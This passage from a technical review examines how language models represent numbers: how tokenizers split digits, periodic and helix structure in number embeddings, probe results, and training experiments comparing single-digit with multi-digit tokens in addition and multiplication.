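The distance between neighbouring numbers shows the same thing more directly. The step from 9 to 10 ranged from 1.42 times the ordinary step in Phi to 2.29 times in Mistral, with the two Llama models in between. Identifying whether a number has one digit or two is a separate ability. Gemma and Qwen could do this, while Llama, Mistral and Phi could not, so this ability does not follow the tokenizer either.

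Cacioli tested the effect of these vectors on behaviour only in Llama 3. Pushing them along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence in comparing two numbers by 0.621 at layer 5 but only 0.018 at layer 16. The jump in distance was strongest in the later layers, where pushing the vectors had almost no effect on confidence.

The length of the numbers may also affect how a model calculates. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested Gemma 2 2B on additions with every combination of one to eight digits per operand, 64 in all. They used activation patching to measure how much each attention head mattered for each combination, then compared the resulting patterns. These fell into three groups: operands of equal length, sums in which one operand has a single digit, and all other sums. Accuracy changed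 in a similar way, falling as the numbers grew longer, and was higher when the first operand was the longer one.

Sun, Sun and Shepard conclude that Gemma switches between algorithms instead of applying one general method. The evidence could also have a simpler explanation. Gemma uses one token per digit, so its attention heads have to fetch digits from different places in four-digit and eight-digit numbers, even if the calculation afterwards is the same. Sun, Sun and Shepard patched only attention heads because they took MLPs to mainly retrieve facts, but most work on arithmetic places the calculation in the MLPs. They also did not compare Gemma with a multi-digit model. Testing Llama 3 would show whether the pattern depends on the number of digits or the number of tokens, since Llama 3 uses a single token for numbers up to 999.

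### Why ten digit embeddings cannot test the helix

Fitting the helix to Gemma's embeddings of the digits 0 to 9 would be nearly uninformative, because the fit would have nine free coefficients for each embedding dimension and only ten points. The helix has nine terms, but the sine of period 2 is zero at every integer, so Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, leave it out when they train models to arrange numbers on a helix. The other eight terms, plus a constant for the average position, give the nine coefficients.

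A regression with nine coefficients will fit any ten points well. For ten random vectors, it is expected to explain 8/9 of the variance, or 89%. Shuffling the digits would not change this figure. Holding out two digits to test the prediction, as one would with a longer list, leaves eight points, which are too few to determine nine coefficients.

Ten digits also cannot be used to detect a period of 10, because no two of them are 10 apart. On the circle of period 100, they cover less than a tenth of the circumference, where the sine and cosine form only a slightly curved line.

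### A fair test of the helix

Nobody appears to have published a helix fit for Gemma, Qwen, Mistral or Llama 2. The closest result is from Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, who studied Gemma 2 2B's vectors at the equals sign of three-digit additions. In layer 25 of 26, the sums lay roughly in a circle, arranged by hundreds digit, along the two directions of greatest variation. A circular probe recovered this digit about 92% of the time in the last few layers, as accurately as more flexible probes.

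This circle represents a single digit just before Gemma writes it, so it may reflect how Gemma arranges its ten possible outputs more than how it represents a sum. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan found similar results in Phi-3-mini, which they present as a model with a different tokenizer. But according to Cacioli, the closely related Phi-3.5-mini splits 10 into separate digits, so Phi-3-mini was probably a second single-digit model.

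A proper test would use the vectors at the last digit of each number, in the middle layers, by which point attention can have brought in information from the earlier digits. All the numbers should have the same number of digits, for example 10 to 99, so that the jump at 10 cannot distort the fit.

The experimenter then has to remove the last digit's own contribution, which would by itself produce circles of periods 2, 5 and 10. To do this, the experimenter averages the vectors of 17, 27, 37 and so on, subtracts this average from each of them, and does the same for the other nine last digits. Only the straight line and the circle of period 100 can explain what remains.

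Even that circle could come from copying the tens digit. The table shows where three numbers would fall on the circle if the model represented the whole number, and where they would fall if it had only copied a tens digit that was itself arranged on a circle.

| Number | Position for the whole number | Position for a copied tens digit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 144° | 144° |
| 49 | 176.4° | 144° |
| 50 | 180° | 180° |

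A true helix places 49 next to 50, whereas a copied digit keeps 49 with 40. The straight line cannot distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the tens digit once the last-digit averages are removed. A good overall fit cannot distinguish them either, since a smooth circle would explain about 97% of the variance even if the digit were copied. The helix therefore has to be compared directly with a digit code, which represents each number as the sum of a vector for its tens digit and a vector for its last digit. The better description is the one that more accurately predicts a number left out of the fit, such as 49.

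Hong and colleagues use a control that would be useful here, a helix with the same coordinates assigned to the numbers in shuffled order. In a single-digit model, the shuffle should exchange only the tens digits, so that each number keeps its last digit. The procedure should also be run on GPT-J and Llama 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark never compared their helix with a digit code, so it is not certain that the multi-digit models would pass.

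The last step is to test whether the model uses the vector. Suppose Gemma is answering 57 + 21 = 78, and the experimenter replaces the vector at the 7 of 57 with the vector at the 7 of 47. The token is the same, so any effect must come from information about the tens digit. If the model adds with a whole-number representation at that position, the first digit of its answer should change from 7 to 6. If it takes the tens digit from the previous token, as Zhu and colleagues' patching suggests for Mistral, the answer should stay at 78. Patching in a fitted helix would make sense only if patching in the real vector changes the answer.

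## Training experiments that vary how numbers are split

Researchers can isolate the effect of the tokenizer by training small models from scratch and changing only how numbers are split. Comparing Llama 3 with Gemma 2 cannot isolate it, because the two models differ in many other ways. Most of the training experiments use addition, because a program can generate as many sums as needed and check every answer.

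### Addition with one token per number or several

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters from random weights, using 3 billion tokens made up only of sums of the form a + b = c. Only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the training loss. The researchers ran each task with two random seeds for each of two optimizers, AdamW and Muon.

In nine-digit addition, the addends had one to nine digits, and a tokenizer like Llama 3's split the longer ones into three-digit chunks. In three-digit addition, the addends and their sum were all below 1000, so every number was a single token. Only 500,500 sums meet that condition, and the models went through their training data about a thousand times.

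| | Nine-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per addend | one to three | one |
| Fourier spikes | at periods 2, 5 and 10 with both optimizers | different for each optimizer and seed |
| Linear probes for mod 2, 5 and 10 | near-perfect | near chance |
| Circular probe for mod 10 | 84% accuracy | 11% accuracy |

The circular probe predicts the last digit from an angle alone, and guessing would be right 10% of the time.

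In nine-digit addition, accuracy on new sums rose smoothly to nearly 100% in every run. Results for three-digit addition were far less predictable. With one seed, the AdamW model memorized its training sums and then, after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, abruptly began to solve new ones. With the other seed, it never fully learned even the training sums. Training with Muon produced spikes at frequencies unrelated to periods 2, 5 and 10.

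The successful AdamW run shows that a model can learn to add new pairs of numbers even though mod-T probes on its embeddings stay near chance. Zhou and colleagues had already seen something similar in GPT-2 XL, which learned addition without any spikes when trained from random weights.

Comparing these two tasks does not isolate the tokenizer's effect, because both use the same tokens for 0 to 999. The tasks differ in the length of the numbers and in the supply of data, since nine-digit addition offers practically unlimited new sums. In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues varied the tokenizer, training models on six-digit addition with either three-digit chunks or a tokenizer that gives most six-digit numbers their own token. Only the model with chunks developed the spikes and allowed accurate probes.

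Even in this comparison, some of the missing structure could come from too little training. A tokenizer for six-digit numbers needs close to a million number tokens, so if both models are trained on the same number of sums, each six-digit token appears less than a thousandth as often as each three-digit token. Both tokenizers also use multi-digit tokens, so the experiment does not compare Llama 3's way of splitting numbers with Gemma 2's.

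### Why chunks make addition wrap around

In 347,231 + 215,904 = 563,135, the tokenizer splits the addends into 347 · 231 and 215 · 904, and the answer into 563 · 135.

The last chunks add up to 231 + 904 = 1135, which is too long for one token. The model has to write 135 and add the remaining 1 to the other chunk, where 347 + 215 + 1 = 563. In general, each chunk of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000,$$

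where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the chunks of the addends and $\gamma_i$ is a carry of 0 or 1. There is never a carry into the last chunk. The formula requires chunks that line up by place value, which they do here because all three numbers have six digits.

If two chunks can each be anything from 0 to 999, about half of all pairs add up to 1000 or more, and the resulting chunk keeps only the last three digits of the sum. A model that represented only magnitude would have trouble with these sums, because the resulting chunk is smaller than both of the chunks being added. For example, 231 + 904 = 1135, which leaves 135. Remainders are more useful, but only for periods that divide 1000, because subtracting 1000 doesn't change those remainders.

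| Period | Remainder of 231 | Remainder of 904 | Expected remainder of the sum | Actual remainder of 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Dropping 1000 from the sum 1135 doesn't change its position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, because 1000 is a whole number of turns around each. The remainders for periods 3 and 7 do change, because 1000 is not a multiple of either.

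In single-token addition, the sum never wraps around. For example, in 231 + 304 = 535, the remainders mod 3 and mod 7 add up correctly, and so do positions on a straight line. Fu and colleagues point out that these sums are equally correct modulo 1000 and modulo 1111, so the task does not favour one set of periods over another.

The wrapping can affect the embeddings directly because all of these models have tied embeddings, meaning the same table supplies the input vectors and produces the logits. A model with separate tables might develop the periodic structure only in its output table, where a probe on the input embeddings would miss it.

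The mathematical part of this explanation is incomplete. Fu and colleagues argue that addition modulo 1000 pushes the embeddings towards a high $\Phi_{1000}$, and therefore towards power at every period that divides 1000. But when the table contains exactly 1000 numbers, $\Phi_{1000}$ includes every frequency except zero:

$$\Phi_{1000} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{999} \|F_{\ell/1000}\|^2 = \sum_{n=0}^{999} \|e(n) - \mu\|^2.$$

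This is the total variation among the embeddings, which can be large without any peak at period 10, even in a model trained on single-token addition. Any wave that completes a whole number of cycles in 1000 integers is compatible with the wrapping, including one with three cycles and a period of 333⅓. Chunked addition therefore rules out periods such as 3 and 7 but does not by itself select 2, 5 and 10.

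In experiments with different number bases, probes succeeded in bases 10 and 15 but not in base 16. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder mod 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, one mod 2 and one mod 5, but 16 is a power of a single prime, so a remainder mod 16 can't be split this way.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because in base 16 whether a sum is even or odd still depends only on whether the addends are even or odd, so a model could solve that part separately. The base-16 model may also have circles even though the probes failed, because mod-2 and mod-16 probes would not detect circles with no short whole-number period. The networks that Nanda's group trained on addition modulo 113, a prime, arranged numbers on circles of this kind, and similar circles could produce the scattered peaks in base 16.

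### Why Llama 3 has the structure for single tokens

Llama 3 8B's embeddings of 0 to 999 give near-perfect scores for mod 2, 5 and 10, although training on single-token addition does not produce this structure. Fu and colleagues attribute it to ordinary text instead. Their own models learned from web pages to separate last digits, without any special arithmetic training.

Web text also contains populations, prices and other long numbers, which Llama 3 splits into chunks. When these numbers appear with their total, predicting the total's last chunk is the same wrapping problem as in nine-digit addition. Both routes could therefore have contributed to the structure in Llama 3. The experiments show that each route can produce it, but not how much each contributed.

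### Separating what a model reads from what it writes

A tokenizer splits numbers in both a model's input and its output. In September 2026, Baeumel and colleagues separated the two by training models on every combination of single-digit and whole-number tokens for input and output. For example, one model received 347 and 231 as one token each but had to produce 578 as three tokens.

The models were transformers with four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. All four versions had the same vocabulary, the numbers 0 to 999 and three other symbols, so the architecture did not have to change. The researchers trained each model from random weights for 200,000 steps on sums up to 999. They trained 180 models per version, using ten seeds for each of 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, for a total of 720.

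The main experiment reversed the digits, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A model that writes one digit at a time then starts with the units, so it never has to anticipate a carry. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums, averaged over the five best models of each version.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Whole answer | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
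| Single digits | Whole number | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Whole number | Single digits | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Whole number | Whole number | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the difference in performance comes mainly from how numbers are split in the output. Their training curves support this. With the best settings, models that wrote numbers digit by digit learned quickly with every random seed, while models that wrote each number whole did not learn reliably.

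The final accuracies are less clear. Writing single digits instead of whole numbers raises accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of input. Reading single digits raises it by 7.5 points, averaged over the two kinds of output. Accuracy is low only when both the input and the output use whole numbers. The table includes only the best models, so it shows what a successful run can achieve rather than how often runs succeed, but it gives no reason to think the input is unimportant.

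The version with whole numbers on both sides gets 14.7% of all answers wrong and the units digit wrong in 14.3%, so nearly every wrong answer has the wrong units digit. A model that had learned the approximate size of a sum better than its remainder mod 10 would make errors like these.

### Which digits a probe finds at the equals sign

Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes on the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model starts to write, with a separate probe for each digit of the answer. In models with whole-number output, the probes recovered all three digits by the last layer. In models with single-digit output, they recovered only the units digit, because these models write the answer in reverse order, starting with the units. Accuracy for the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance in these models, regardless of how they received the addends.

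The minimal computation hypothesis is that a model computes what it needs to predict its next token, and training puts no direct pressure on it to compute more. In the reversed order, predicting the first token requires only the units digits of the two addends.

The ordinary order is a stricter test because the hundreds digit can depend on a carry from the digits to its right. When the researchers repeated the experiment in this order, the later digits became easier to find. The table shows the probes' last-layer accuracy for the two models with single-digit output.

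| Input tokens | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, ordinary order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, ordinary order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Whole number | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The increase fits the hypothesis, since writing the first digit correctly now requires some information about the later ones. The second digit is easier to find than the third, which makes sense because the second digit affects the first more often.

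The two rows differ greatly even though both models write single digits, so input tokens have a large effect on what a probe can find. One possible reason is that a whole-number embedding brings all three digits of an addend to the equals sign together, whereas a model with single-digit input can fetch only the digits it needs. The first row is the closest match to Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and its accuracy of 0.13 for the units digit is consistent with the probes on those models, which stayed below 24%.

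A model does not necessarily learn digits in the order it writes them. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers with single-digit tokens learned to add four numbers, some writing the answer in the ordinary order and others in reverse. The models learned the higher digits before the lower ones, the opposite of the order taught in school. Reversing the answer removes the need to look ahead, but a model may still first learn the digits that determine the answer's approximate size.

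For production models, the output-supervision view has only indirect support. For example, Baeumel and colleagues found three circuits for digits in Llama 3 but one dominant circuit in Gemma 2. Each model uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so the difference could come from how numbers are split in either one. The view also concerns ordinary next-token training. Later training that rewards a complete solution, or prompting that lets a model write out intermediate steps, changes what the model has to compute at once.

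Researchers often overlook this difference. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning, which they found by searching titles for words such as "math", "number" and "arithmetic". Only 9.2% of the papers reported how the models they tested split numbers, and none of those discussed how the tokenizer changes the training task. The survey does not estimate how many of the papers' conclusions would change if they accounted for the tokenizer.

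### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The two studies can appear to contradict each other. Fu and colleagues found that using one token per number left the embeddings without useful periodic structure, but Baeumel and colleagues found that a probe could recover more of an answer's digits when the answer was written as one token.

The difference comes from where the probes are applied. The embedding of 135 is the same in every sum, whereas the residual stream at the equals sign contains the results of the model's calculation so far. A model's number embeddings can have no recognizable order even if its later layers compute all three digits of an answer.

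Both studies include single-token addition with answers up to 999, and their results there agree. In both, success depended on the random seed. In the model with whole-number tokens on both sides, Baeumel and colleagues found that a linear probe only partially recovered the units digit, a probe with a hidden layer did much better, and a circular probe failed. Single-token addition therefore did not reliably produce a circle for the units digit in either study, even in models that mostly gave the right answer.

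The mechanism that produces structure with three-digit chunks should also produce it with single digits. Each digit of a sum is the result of addition modulo 10, so a model with tied embeddings that adds digit by digit should tend to arrange its ten digit embeddings with periods 2, 5 and 10.

The closest test comes from multiplication. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, with one token per digit and the units first. Here, too, each digit of the answer is a sum modulo 10:

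$$c_k = (s_k + r_{k-1}) \bmod 10, \qquad s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j,$$

where $r_{k-1}$ is the carry from the previous position. One model trained only on problems and answers, and got fewer than 1% of new products right. The other also saw the intermediate steps at first, and the researchers removed these gradually during training. It reached 100%.

In the successful model, the vectors just before the output placed the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits formed one pentagon and the odd digits the other, with each digit directly across from the one that differs from it by 5. This shape combines a component of period 2 with a circle of period 5. Waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 also described the digit embeddings well. The failed model's vectors showed no obvious pattern.

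With only ten points, a good fit is weak evidence. Bai and colleagues' formula has a constant and five other terms, so it would explain about 56% of the variance even for ten random vectors. The prism is more convincing because it appears in the three directions of greatest variation, which the researchers found without using the formula. The contrast with the failed model shows that single-digit tokens alone do not guarantee periodic structure, at least in a model that hasn't learned the task. But the prism describes individual digits, so it is not evidence that the model represents a number such as 47 as a whole.

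### Giving the model a helix during training

If a model with whole-number tokens learns slowly because it must discover tens and units by itself, supplying that structure should speed it up. Hong and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with an extra training objective that pulls the model's number vectors towards a helix. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{l \in S}\big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(H_l, F)\big).$$

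Here $H_l$ contains the vectors for all the numbers after layer $l$, $F$ contains their coordinates on the helix, $S$ is the set of layers involved, and λ sets the strength of the pull. CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the relations between the numbers in the two arrangements. It equals 1 when the arrangements differ only in position, rotation or overall size.

To test the effect of the tokenizer, the researchers trained a 53-million-parameter model on 300 million tokens, 93% from web text and 7% from addition problems with addends from 10 to 99. They then split the numbers into single digits and left every other token unchanged. The table shows how many training tokens the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new sums.

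| Number tokens | Ordinary training | With a prior such as the helix |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 205 million | 37 to 41 million |
| Single digits | 31 million | 20 to 33 million |

Single-digit tokens made the model reach 90% accuracy 6.6 times sooner. Adding a prior to them helped little and, with some priors, not at all. With whole-number tokens, a prior made the model learn about five times faster, nearly as fast as with single-digit tokens alone. Hong and colleagues infer that the prior mainly supplies the place value that single-digit tokens provide automatically.

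The model with whole-number tokens and a prior still had to write each answer as one token, yet it learned almost as quickly as the model that wrote digits. Most of the advantage of single-digit tokens in this experiment therefore does not seem to depend on grading each digit separately. The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of input and output, because these models also had tied input and output embeddings, and a better arrangement of the numbers could have made whole answers easier to write.

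Other experiments tested whether the helix matters. A helix with its positions assigned to the wrong numbers gave no benefit or slowed learning. A separate circle for each digit worked almost as well as the correct helix, averaging 84.9% accuracy over training compared with 88.2%. A code with one direction for each tens digit and one for each units digit gave 75 to 85% of the benefit of the helix. Most of the benefit therefore comes from representing place value, and the smooth circular form adds some more.

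The researchers also fine-tuned an early version of OLMo 2 1B on two-digit addition with different targets. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with fine-tuning without a target.

| Target for the number vectors | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Helix | +29.5 |
| Separate codes for tens and units | +10.0 |
| Remainders that a linear probe can separate | +7.3 |
| Spikes without separable remainders | −2.4 |

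The last row is an experimental counterpart to the theorem that spikes do not guarantee a working probe. Forcing spikes into the vectors did not help the model add, but making the remainders separable did. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the helix again helped most, and spikes without separable remainders again lowered accuracy. The helix did not help with every operation, however. When OLMo 2 7B learned three operations together, a helix target raised accuracy on addition and subtraction at the two earlier checkpoints and lowered it on multiplication by about 11 points.

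One result also suggests a limit to what small models learn about numbers from text. Hong and colleagues excluded some three-digit numbers from every arithmetic problem, so these numbers appeared only in web text. Without a prior on their embeddings, the model correctly added those between 700 and 999 at most about 11% of the time. With a helix imposed on the embeddings until the end of training, accuracy reached 99%. Web text alone had evidently not produced embeddings of these numbers that the model could use for addition, though Llama 3 was trained on vastly more text.

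### Language models with single-digit tokens

Fu and colleagues used Llama 3's tokenizer for all their models trained on text, and trained their models with other tokenizers only on addition. Their experiments therefore do not test whether ordinary text leads a model with a single-digit tokenizer to form periodic representations of whole numbers.

Several groups have trained suitable models, but they measured performance instead of representations. Hong and colleagues trained a single-digit model on web text and reported only how fast it learned to add. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports on small models trained on text and numerical tasks together. Models with single-digit tokens consistently outperformed those with tokens of up to three digits, although the single-digit models needed more tokens to write the same number. This agrees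 with the performance results of the addition experiments, but it does not show how either kind of model represents numbers.

The most promising material comes from two collections of models built to study tokenizers in general. *TokSuite* (2025) contains 14 language models with the same initialization, architecture and mix of training data, each with a different existing tokenizer. According to *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), the tokenizers include those of Gemma, Qwen, Llama, GPT-2 and GPT-4o. Comparing the models with the Gemma and Llama tokenizers would avoid the differences in architecture and training data that complicate every comparison between the original Gemma and Llama models.

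The other collection comes from *TokEval*, which covers 46 tokenizer configurations in language models with 1.27 billion parameters. Five of the tokenizers in its main comparison have no token with more than one digit, and another groups digits in threes from the right. The models are public, so anyone could run mod-T probes on the last token of each number in the middle layers, or the fuller helix test that hasn't yet been run on Gemma 2, but apparently nobody has published either for these models.

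Even these models would not completely isolate the effect of how numbers are split, because the tokenizers in both *TokSuite* and *TokEval* also split ordinary words differently. In *TokEval*, the five single-digit tokenizers all use the UnigramLM algorithm, whereas the one with right-aligned groups uses byte pair encoding. A stricter comparison would use two versions of one tokenizer, one that separates digits and one that allows groups of three, as Hong and colleagues did in their test of learning speed.
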